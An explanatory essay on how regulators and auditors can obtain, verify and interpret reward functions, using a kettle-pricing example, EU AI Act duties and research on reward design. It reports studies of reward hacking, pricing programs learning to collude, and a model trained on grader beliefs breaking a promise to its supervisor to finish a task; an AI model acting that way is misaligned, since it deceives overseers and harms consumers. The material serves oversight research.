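# Auditing and regulating reward functions, and why a specified objective does not settle how a trained system behaves

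## What a reward function is and what an audit of one can ask

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each action a learning system takes during training. It is part of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, the reward function scores the action, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more common. Engineers have used this method to build game-playing programs, robot controllers and chat assistants, and firms can use it to set prices. The designer uses the reward function to specify what counts as success, so it seems a natural thing to inspect for anyone who must decide whether such a system is safe or lawful. Auditing a reward function means obtaining the rule, working out which behaviour it favours, and comparing that with what the trained system does.

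### A shop that learns to set its price

Suppose a shop buys kettles at €10 each and leaves the selling price to a program. Every morning the program receives an *observation*: the prices that the shop and its only rival charged yesterday. It then takes an *action*, which here means charging either €15 or €18. In the evening the reward function computes the day's *reward*:

reward = (price − cost) × units sold

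Customers compare the two shops, so the reward depends on the rival's price as well.

| | Rival charges €15 | Rival charges €18 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges €15 | 24 sold, reward 120 | 40 sold, reward 200 |
| Shop charges €18 | 5 sold, reward 40 | 20 sold, reward 160 |

The shop earns more today at €15, whatever the rival does. If the rival's figures are the same, €15 is the competitive price, at which no firm gains by changing its own price in a single round. Any higher price is supracompetitive. Both shops would still earn more if both charged €18.

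Reinforcement learning usually aims at more than today's reward. The *return* is the total of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counted for less:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \gamma^3 R_4 + \dots$$

$R_1$ is the first day's reward, $R_2$ the second day's, and so on. Each further day of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$, only the first day's reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 160 a day, continued indefinitely, has a discounted total of 160/(1 − 0.9), or 1,600.

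The discount factor can change which of two plans has the higher return. A rival might charge €18 until the shop undercuts it, and €15 from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying at €18 brings a return of 1,600, while cutting to €15 brings 200 on the first day and 120 a day after that, a return of 1,280. With $\gamma = 0.3$, cutting brings the higher return, about 251 compared with about 229 for staying. The two returns are equal at $\gamma = 0.5$. The reward formula is the same in every case, so an auditor who has the formula but not the discount factor cannot tell which plan scores higher under the objective.

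A *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the system observes into what it does, often by giving each action a probability. For example, part of a pricing system's policy might be "If the rival charged €18 yesterday, charge €18 with probability 0.7." The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a thermostat to show how a policy differs from a reward. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One policy the thermostat might learn is to switch the heater on below 70°F and off at or above it. Whether that policy is the best one depends on how fast the room warms and cools, which neither the reward nor the policy specifies.

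Training uses the reward function to shape the system's behaviour. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes a common version in three steps. First, the system acts. Then the reward function scores the record of what it did. An optimisation procedure then changes the system's internal parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For example, a kettle-pricing program might start by choosing €15 half the time and €18 half the time, against a rival fixed at €18, with $\gamma = 0$. Over a hundred practice days, each day at €15 scores 200 and each day at €18 scores 160, so the average is 180. The procedure raises the probability of €15, perhaps to 55%, and the three steps repeat. After enough rounds, the program almost always charges €15.

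In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, the economist Harrington (2019) describes pricing programs that track reward differently, using Q-learning. Such a program stores an estimated long-run value for every combination of situation and price. It picks the price with the highest value for its situation, then revises that one entry when the profit comes in. Harrington distinguishes the *learning algorithm*, which searches for a way to set prices, from the *pricing rule* it finds, though people often call both "the algorithm". The reward function is part of the learning algorithm, and the pricing rule is the policy.

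### Three forms of reward

The kettle reward is a formula in code. Language models can also have rewards of this form when a program can check the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives mathematics and coding as the main cases, where a scoring function verifies the final answer or test cases check the code. These rewards are the easiest to audit. But as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, someone still has to choose how much to reward a correct answer and whether to reward style or length as well.

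Nobody knows how to write a formula for a kind and useful reply to an angry customer. For tasks like that, developers often train a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from human or AI judgements to produce the reward. Usually, people compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the network learns to give the preferred response a higher number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this reward "at best a proxy objective", meaning a measurable score that stands in for what the designer wants. The textbook also notes that the mathematics is simpler in this setting, because the whole response usually counts as a single action with a single reward and there is normally no discounting. A reward model is harder to audit than a hand-written reward function, because it has no line of code that explains why one reply scored 0.8 and another 0.3. An auditor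 can instead study the comparisons used to train it and see how it scores test responses.

The third form is an instruction or grading rubric in words, which a language model applies as judge. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a weighted sum:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

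Each $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ is its weight and $s$ is the judge's score on it. If the kettle shop trained a customer-service chatbot, one criterion might be "gives the correct refund deadline", with weight 3, and another "apologises", with weight 1. With scores of 0 or 1, a curt but correct reply gets 3 and an apologetic but wrong one gets 1. Shan and Shao treat the "constitutions" that some developers write, which are lists of general principles for a model's conduct, as the most general criteria of this kind, fixed before anyone has seen the prompt.

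Shan and Shao recommend rubrics partly because people can read and audit them, unlike the single opaque number from a reward model. This is true of the criteria and weights, but another neural network produces the scores, and they note that a rubric's wording and formatting can change those scores. Reading a rubric is therefore not enough to know how that network will apply it.

Developers also mix the forms. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts what a digital environment will show next. A judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the developers multiplied the average by 5. For some of the data, code also checked the prediction and returned 0 or 25. The developers combined rubric and code nine to one, and described the code as an anchor against reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy in a way the designer did not want. When the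 judge failed to return a valid score, the reward fell to 0. Someone auditing this reward would need the rubric, the judge's instructions (which varied by domain), the checking code, the mixing ratio and the fallback rule.

### What is left of the reward after training

After training, the shop could delete the reward function and the program would price kettles exactly as before, because the policy computes today's prices from yesterday's and does not need the score. Deployed systems usually work this way. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* makes this its main point, and argues that even in training "the model itself never 'gets' the reward". A procedure outside the model uses the reward to select parameters. The reward function is therefore evidence about how the system was made, but it does not steer the system in use.

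Pricing software may be an exception. Harrington opens with a scenario in which two firms install learning algorithms that keep experimenting in the live market, and each day's profit keeps changing the pricing rule. The reward function is still shaping conduct there, and a rule that an auditor examines on Monday may have changed by Friday. An auditor should therefore establish early whether learning continues after installation. An auditor who can switch learning off can study a *frozen policy*, which at least stays the same from one test to the next.

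A frozen language model may also have learned something about how graders work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3 model and further trained two copies of each on invented documents. The first copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the second's implied that it rewards honesty. The copies then faced a task that forced a choice between finishing and keeping a promise to a supervisor. For a late snapshot, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. These snapshots had received no safety training, so the numbers may not carry over to a released product. But they show that a model's beliefs about a reward can affect how it behaves, and those beliefs may be false, as they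 were here by design. So even for a frozen model, an auditor would have to find out what the model believes about the grader, which can't be determined from the text of the actual reward function.

A prompt is a different kind of objective. Suppose the shop does no training and instead tells a finished language model to "set prices to maximise long-run profit". The model processes that sentence every time it chooses a price, so deleting it could change tomorrow's price. If the same sentence were a criterion in a grading rubric, it would shape the model during training, but the model would not process it afterwards. An auditor who receives such a sentence from a company therefore needs to know whether it was used in a prompt or in a training rubric.

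### From intention to behaviour

Between what a designer wants and what happens in the market there is a chain:

what the designer wants → reward function → training → policy → behaviour in the world

The kettle shop's owner wants a business that makes money for years and keeps its customers. The reward function counts daily margin and has no term for customers who feel cheated and never return, so it already differs from what the owner wants. The policy is then trained in a simulator that uses a guess about demand and a stand-in for the rival. It can do well there and still have learned the wrong goal, even if the reward was right; researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Finally, the policy meets the real rival, which may not resemble the stand-in at all.

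*Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes several choices that alter a system's behaviour, most of them outside the reward formula. One is the horizon of the task. Rewarding a car for minimising travel time leads to very different driving if the task is to stay in a lane than if it is to cross a city. Another is what the system can observe. A car whose sensors cover only the road surface shifts risk onto pedestrians, whatever its reward. The system can also change its environment. If a news recommender learns to maximise clicks, editors may start writing clickbait, although the designers had treated the supply of articles as fixed. The paper proposes that developers keep a "Reward Report" that records what a system optimises and why, with a log of every later change.

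An auditor can put four questions to a system of this kind, and they follow the chain.

1. **What was the reward?** For the kettle program this means the formula, the discount factor and some proof that the training run used them.
2. **What does it favour?** This is a matter of analysis. Given the demand figures and a vengeful rival, the kettle reward favours €18 over undercutting if $\gamma$ is above 0.5.
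3. **What did the system learn?** Analysis of the reward gives a prediction here, and training may have stopped short of it or gone elsewhere. The auditor has to examine the policy.
4. **What happens when it meets others?** Two policies that each look harmless against a fixed opponent can do something else against each other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that Q-learning programs in a simulated market consistently learned to charge supracompetitive prices without communicating.

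Answering one of these questions well does not answer the next. For example, a company that honestly discloses its full reward function has answered only the first.

### Why regulators find the idea attractive

Harrington argues for new competition law on the grounds that investigators can inspect a program but not a manager's mind. Economists define collusion by the strategies behind high prices. Each firm keeps its price high because it expects rivals to do the same if it does and to retaliate if it does not. Harrington calls this a reward–punishment scheme, where "reward" means a rival's continued high price, not the training score. When people set prices, the scheme is "latent, inside the managers' heads", and courts cannot observe it. American courts have therefore targeted the communication that helps firms collude, such as meetings and messages. When software sets prices, the pricing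 rule is in the code, and Harrington argues that the law could prohibit certain pricing rules directly.

Software also makes the old approach less useful. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, warns that pricing algorithms may learn to collude without human intervention, oversight or even knowledge. An authority that searched the managers' emails would then find no evidence of collusion. In discrimination law, *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (2019), by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, argues that algorithms can make a decision process easier to examine than a human one, but only if suitable legal requirements are in place.

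Inspecting a pricing program is an attractive idea, but Harrington wants to inspect its pricing rule, which is easy to confuse with its reward function. He concedes that for the most relevant learning algorithms, nobody can extract that rule by reading the code, so investigators would have to feed in data and observe the resulting prices. The reward function is usually far easier to read, but in a pricing program it will mostly turn out to be profit. The authority could have guessed that, and a law-abiding competitor's program maximises profit too.

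## Obtaining the reward and confirming it was the one used

An auditor who asks a pricing company for "the reward function" may well receive only the profit formula, which is one line in a training set-up that may have hundreds of settings. The request has to cover everything that affected which behaviour scored well and how long training reinforced it.

### What to ask for

| Item | Why it matters |
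|---|---|
| Reward code, with all weights | A term with weight 0.01 may do nothing; the same term with weight 10 may decide everything. |
| Discount factor | For the kettle shop, it settles whether undercutting a vengeful rival pays. |
| Penalties and constraints | Engineers may keep these outside the reward file, for example in the simulator or in a filter that blocks certain prices. |
| Reward-model checkpoints (saved copies) and preference data | A developer may retrain the reward model partway through, so one run can have several. The comparisons show what each one learned from. |
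| Grader prompts | New instructions to the judge can change the scores while the rubric stays the same. |
| Training environments | At γ = 0.9, undercutting a practice rival that never reacts has a return of 2,000, against 1,600 for staying at €18. If the rival retaliates, undercutting has a return of only 1,280. |
| Stopping rule | After one round of training, the kettle program still charged €18 on 45% of days. |
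| Log of changes | The reward in the last week of training may differ from the reward in the first. |

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) also recommend that developers report any measure they use to tune a system but leave out of the reward. Suppose a firm trains twenty pricing programs with a discount factor of 0, then installs the one that earned the most over a six-month trial. The trial favours long-run profit, which does not appear in any reward file. Gilbert and colleagues also ask about "engineering tricks", such as scaling inputs or fixing the order of practice tasks, because these small details can change what a system learns.

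### A true formula and a wrong prediction

Suppose the kettle company gives the auditor its reward formula, (price − cost) × units sold, and truthfully says that the discount factor γ is 0. The shop then earns more at €15 whatever the rival does, so the auditor predicts the competitive price.

But an engineer worried about price wars had added a line to the simulator that subtracts 100 from the reward whenever the shop's price is below the rival's price from the day before. The practice rival in the simulator keeps the same price from one day to the next. When that price is €18, undercutting now scores 200 − 100 = 100 and matching scores 160. When it is €15, matching scores 120 and charging €18 scores 40. The program therefore learns to copy the rival's price.

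Everything the company disclosed was true, but two shops that run this program and start at €18 will stay there, and if one cuts its price, the other will cut its own the next day. This is close to the reward–punishment scheme in Harrington's definition of collusion, and any penalty above 40 would produce it.

### What European law makes available

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to keep a technical file. Point 2(b) of the European Commission's text of *Annex IV* requires the file to include "what the system is designed to optimise for" and how the various parameters bear on it. The file must also describe the training data, any trade-offs made to comply with the Act, and relevant changes over the system's lifetime. It must include signed and dated test reports.

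In a guide that is not legally binding, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), expects documentation under point 2(b) to cover the type of model and its architecture, a diagram of how the model interacts with its inputs and outputs, and every parameter, with its importance and its relationship to the optimisation objective. On that reading, a filing for the kettle program would have to explain the discount factor and the undercutting penalty as well as the formula.

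AESIA's own example is less demanding. The sample answer, for an insulin pump, gives the type of model (a recurrent neural network), its inputs (blood pressure, pulse and blood sugar) and the reason the designers left out blood oxygen. It doesn't include what the network was trained to minimise, or whether an overdose counted as a worse error than an underdose. A provider could therefore follow the example closely without telling an auditor the objective.

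The duty doesn't apply to the kettle shop in any case, because retail pricing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list's entry on pricing, which the law firm McCann FitzGerald quotes in *Essential Services Spotlight*, covers life and health insurance for individuals.

The duty has not started yet, either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030. Smaller companies may file a simplified form. The start was delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according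 to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

The file is not public. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 74*, the national authorities that enforce the Act get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. They get source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted tests based on the documentation and data, or found them insufficient. The article does not make clear whether a reward function, which may run only during training, belongs to the source code "of the high-risk AI system", so a cautious auditor would ask for it as documentation.

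Each year, the national authorities must report to competition authorities anything that may bear on competition law. The EU's AI Office has further powers over AI systems in very large online platforms, and over most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Under the Digital Omnibus, it can inspect premises, demand explanations, appoint outside auditors and order a company to retain data. The retention order may matter most here, because a company that has deleted its training records can't show what it did. But the AI Office may use what it collects with these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a cartel investigator could not count on getting it.

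### The rule for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, including large language models, already have a separate duty. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), in nearly the same wording as Annex IV, requires them to document "what the model is designed to optimise for". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Some open-source models are exempt.

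Providers can use a standard form from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The recommended length is 400 words for the whole training process and 200 for the reasons behind the main choices. The form's sample answer covers the reward stage in one sentence, describing a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" to make it more helpful and better aligned with human values. An auditor would learn from this that preference data existed, but not who made the comparisons, whether a reward model was trained on them, or what else the training rewarded.

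The AI Office can request information beyond what is on the form if it needs it for its work. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. Companies that build products on the model don't receive the training-process entry, so a shop that bases its pricing on someone else's language model has no right under the form to see what that model's training rewarded.

The code also requires signatories to describe how a model is meant to behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that they must describe the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, what it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives in use). The paper, which was written in a personal capacity and not for GovAI, argues that the description must include any detail that could significantly affect systemic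 risk. An auditor could compare the description with the reward, but the description can't replace the reward.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues designed the Reward Report for systems that keep changing. A report starts with who runs the system and when a given reward is active. It then covers the purpose of the optimisation, including known cases of reward hacking in the same field; the people affected and how they can contest a decision; the technical details of the reward, data and algorithm; test results; and a maintenance plan. The plan includes a date for the next review, events that should trigger an earlier one, and a changelog.

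Gilbert and colleagues want updates after deployment because a system can change the setting its designers assumed. Their example is Los Gatos, California, where routing apps sent drivers along suburban short cuts that couldn't carry the traffic. For the kettle shop, the change might be a rival installing its own pricing program. The shop's reward function would be the same, but the section on the environment, which described a rival with fixed habits, would now be wrong. A threshold in the maintenance plan, such as a month of prices above €17, could prompt the company to carry out a review.

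The paper's worked examples cover Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. The researchers corresponded with BlenderBot's designers and asked, among other things, how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would lead the company to take the chatbot offline. They also opened a public repository for reports from others. The format doesn't appear to have become routine at any large developer. Neither Annex IV nor the code's form uses it, although Annex IV requires a record of changes.

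### Checking that the disclosed reward was the one used

A company can write a thorough Reward Report about a reward it never used. It can be fined for supplying misleading information to the AI Office, but only if someone discovers that the information is misleading.

Checking logs is the easiest method. If the company recorded each observation, action and reward during training, the auditor can apply the disclosed formula to the observations and actions and compare the results with the recorded rewards. On a day when the kettle shop undercut a rival at €18, the formula gives 200 but the log would show 100, which exposes the hidden penalty. If the company used a reward model, the auditor also needs the checkpoint in use at that moment. But the company writes the log, and it could produce a clean one in an afternoon by running the disclosed formula over the old actions. The law is also of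 little help, because Annex IV lists test logs but not training logs.

**Partial retraining** is harder to fool. The company saves the policy at regular intervals, along with the data and random seeds for each stretch of training. The auditor picks some stretches, reruns them with the disclosed reward, and checks whether each arrives at the next saved copy. If a hidden reward affected a fraction $f$ of the stretches and the auditor reruns $n$ at random, the chance of hitting at least one is

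$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

Suppose training is divided into 1,000 stretches that take equal amounts of computation, and the auditor reruns 20 of them, using about 2% of the original computation. If a hidden reward affected a tenth of the stretches, the sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one affected stretch. If it affected only 1%, the chance would be about 18%.

Reruns rarely match exactly because different chips round numbers differently, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance, which a cheat can try to exploit. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind, called "proof-of-learning", in 2021, and in 2023 Fang, Jia and colleagues showed ways to forge the records. If the pricing program is small, the auditor can skip sampling and retrain all of it, several times if necessary. Retraining only works this way if the program learned in a simulator. Nobody can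 rerun last year's market, so if the program learned from live sales, the auditor would have to replay recorded prices and sales.

Cryptographic commitments stop a company from rewriting its records undetected. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one character of the file changes. The company gives the regulator the fingerprint of its reward code before training begins. When it later discloses the code, anyone with the fingerprint can quickly check that the file is the same. The company should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, since a rival could otherwise work out the reward's weights by trying likely values until the fingerprint matched.

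By itself, a commitment proves only that the file existed on a certain date, so the company could still deposit one reward function and train with another. A commitment is more useful when combined with partial retraining. If the company must commit to each saved copy of the model as training proceeds, it can't invent a convenient history after learning which stretches of training the auditor has picked. The Code of Practice form already includes a hash of the finished model where the company distributes it as a file. This hash helps to show which model the documents describe, but not which reward function was used to train it.

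**Zero-knowledge proofs of training** would confirm that the reward a company disclosed was the one it used. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Here the statement would be that this reward function, applied by this procedure to these committed data, produced this model. The company could reveal the reward and keep the data and the model secret.

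The obstacle to proving how a system was trained is computing time. In 2024 Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues reported that proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days, and large language models have thousands of times as many parameters. For reinforcement learning, the company would also have to prove the computations done by the simulator and any reward model. A pricing program that stores its values in a table should take much less time to prove, because each update takes only a few multiplications.

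These checks cover only one training run. The starting copy may already have learned from a different reward, and the company may have trained the final copy further before installing it. The auditor therefore needs training records that go back to random starting values, and a fingerprint of the installed program that matches the last saved copy. If the program keeps learning in the shop, the fingerprint will stop matching on the first day, and the company would have to keep committing to new copies for as long as the program runs.

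### The trade-secret objection

Companies can reasonably object that this material is valuable. Preference data cost money to collect, and a grader prompt may take months of trial and error to write. Regulators should also take seriously a pricing company's argument that rivals might find it easier to coordinate on high prices if they could read exactly how its program responds to them.

That is a good argument against publication, but a weaker one against confidential inspection. The AI Act binds authorities to protect trade secrets, and the Code of Practice requires requests for a model's documentation to state their legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary. In the United States, the judgment in the case of RealPage, a rent-pricing company, also gives the government inspection powers. An auditor can work on the company's premises or through a remote connection, and take away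 results rather than the company's files.

Some risk remains, since inspectors can leak information and authorities can suffer break-ins. The profit formula is hardly a secret, but companies would most like to withhold the demand model, the practice rivals and the penalties. In the kettle example, the auditor needed both the practice rivals and the penalties to predict the price.

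## Reading the reward

Once an auditor has the right reward function, they still have to work out which behaviour it favours. The text can mislead them because the size of a change in the rewards may not match its effect on the best behaviour. If the kettle company counted profit in cents, or subtracted a fixed rent of €50 a day, every reward would change but the best prices would not. But if the simulator's hidden undercutting penalty rose only from 39 to 41, matching a rival at €18 would become better than undercutting it.

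### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose the company also trains a robot to carry kettles from a shelf to a packing table, where the task ends. The robot can go straight to the table over a bumpy floor, which breaks some kettles and earns a reward of 5. It can also enter a corridor, which earns nothing, and go on to the table, which earns 10. From the corridor, it can instead turn back to the shelf for no reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the corridor route has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 5 for the direct route, so it is the best plan.

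Early in training the robot rarely finds the corridor route, so the engineers want to give it a hint. Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. One engineer proposes a bonus of 3 each time the robot enters the corridor. Another uses a result that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for the final state. For each move from a state s to a state s′, add

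$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. Whatever potentials the engineer chooses, the best policy stays the same. Here the engineer picks 2 for the shelf, 10 for the corridor and 0 for the table. Entering the corridor then gains 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and going on to the table loses 10.

| | Original | Bonus of 3 | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, shelf to corridor | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Reward, corridor to table | 10 | 10 | 0 |
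| Reward, corridor to shelf | 0 | 0 | −8.2 |
| Reward, shelf straight to table | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **Return**, corridor route | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| **Return**, straight to table | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **Return**, back and forth forever | 0 | 15.8 | −2 |

The bonus changes one number, and the robot now does best by walking in and out of the corridor forever. The potential-based version ranks the three plans exactly as the original does, although it changes all four numbers and looks wrong because it gives nothing for delivering kettles by the corridor.

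This works because the added terms cancel. Along any path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they sum to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once. Each plan's return therefore falls by the potential of the starting state, which is 2 here, and the robot can't choose where it starts. Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that this holds however the environment behaves, so an auditor can treat the two rewards as equivalent without knowing the environment.

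The γ in the formula has to be the one used in training. If the company trained the robot with γ = 0.4, the original reward would favour going straight to the table (5 against 4), but the potential-based column would still favour the corridor (7 against 3). Jenner and Gleave also warn that shaping can make the best policy easier or harder to find. Two equivalent rewards have the same best policy, but training may find it with only one of them.

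### Tasks that no standard reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that for some tasks, no Markov reward correctly specifies the goal. A Markov reward is the standard kind, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do.

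A rule that a competition authority might like raises the same difficulty. Suppose the kettle program receives only the rival's price from yesterday, and the rival chooses between €15 and €18 by tossing a coin. The authority doesn't mind which price the shop charges, as long as the shop doesn't respond to the rival. It would accept "always €15" or "always €18", but not copying the rival's price or always charging the other one.

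Each policy's expected return has a part from days after the rival charged €15 (call it L, for low) and a part from days after it charged €18 (H, for high). The subscript is the shop's own price on those days:

| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always €15 | $L_{15} + H_{15}$ |
| Always €18 | $L_{18} + H_{18}$ |
| Copy the rival | $L_{15} + H_{18}$ |
| Do the opposite | $L_{18} + H_{15}$ |

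Under any reward the authority might write, the two acceptable policies have the same combined score as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

Adding information to the state can solve the problem. If the state also included the shop's own price from yesterday, a reward could penalise every price change, and with γ = 0.9 both fixed-price policies would earn more reward than the others. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes an environment and a list of acceptable policies, and either returns a reward that works or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment, which nobody has for a retail market. They also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

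### How experts get rewards wrong

People also write bad rewards when good ones exist. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, design a reward for a simple game. A creature moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to keep it from being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

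One correct reward function gives 1 whenever the creature isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added further hints. The best policy under the submitted reward was the right one for 83% of submissions when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners, which means the other 53% of the experts had failed to specify the task.

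One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The ranking is sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to drink forever and never eat. The creature can collect 0.3 repeatedly by staying at the water, whereas a trip to the food risks a run of negative rewards on the way back. Most participants (83%) at some point judged how good each condition was by itself, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. An auditor who reads a reward line by line can easily make the same mistake.

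Booth and colleagues also found that many experts had fitted their reward to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with some standard algorithm. In a separate computer experiment, they trained programs on 5,196 rewards at different discount factors. How well a reward did at γ = 0.99 barely predicted how well it did at γ = 0.8.

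This was a toy task with a tight time limit, so the failure rates may not carry over to a company with months to spend. But a pricing program has far more than four situations to score, and its designers can't look up the right answer.

### Checks on a written reward

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks for reward functions that need little more than arithmetic. Failing any of the first four shows a problem with the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

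| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, with no proof that they leave the best policy unchanged |
| Wrong ordering | Two trips that people would rank one way and the reward ranks the other |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal returns |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns more than the same trip without it |
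| Missing outcomes | Something people care about, such as passenger comfort, that has no term |
| Double counting | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty that both cover damage to the car |
| Trial and error | Weights that engineers adjusted until one algorithm performed well |
| Incomplete description | No discount factor, time step or rule for when a trip ends |

They applied the checks to rewards from 19 research papers on self-driving cars, ten of which they studied in detail. Consider the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator:

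| Change since the last step | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Each metre of progress towards the goal | +1 |
| Each km/h of extra speed | +0.05 |
| Collision damage going from none to total | −0.00002 |
| The whole car moving onto the pavement | −2 |
| The whole car moving into the opposite lane | −2 |

To check the ordering, Knox and colleagues compared a one-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. They added up the rewards without discounting:

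- **Crash halfway:** 500 for distance, 3 for reaching 60 km/h, −0.00002 for wrecking the car and −2 for leaving the lane, a total of about 501.
- **Stay parked:** 0.
- **Arrive safely:** 1,000 for distance and 3 for speed, a total of 1,003.

People would rather leave the car parked than have it crash, but this reward function gives the crash a higher score. Its penalty for wrecking the car is only as large as its reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The researchers could compare crashing with staying parked for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those scored the crash higher.

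The other two rewards fail the risk-tolerance check. One of them, for crossing a road junction, gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. By the researchers' estimates, a crash has a return of −10.1, waiting until time runs out −1, and a successful crossing 0.8. If p is the chance of success, driving and waiting have equal returns when

$$0.8p - 10.1(1 - p) = -1$$

This gives p ≈ 0.835, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six. The collision penalty would have to be about 18,000 to lower that threshold to one crash in 10,000 attempts. Knox and colleagues estimate that even the strictest of the nine rewards favours driving when the car crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

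If a penalty of 18,000 would teach a beginner never to move, designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, as Knox and colleagues suggest. These were research projects in simulation, and one of the nine was a racing game, but the results suggest that designers had not been doing these calculations. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error, and only one of the ten papers gave a complete description of the problem.

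The ordering check is less useful for pricing. Any profit reward, even a law-abiding company's, ranks both kettle shops charging €18 above both charging €15, although customers would prefer €15.

### Comparing learned rewards

These calculations are much harder when the reward comes from a neural network, because none of its weights is labelled "collision". One approach is to measure how far the learned reward is from a known one. Equivalent rewards can have very different numbers, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a useful distance. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance called EPIC that solves this problem in two steps.

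The first step removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R with a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here a is the action, the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, and 𝔼 means the average over those draws. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over many moves and turns it into a distance:

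$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

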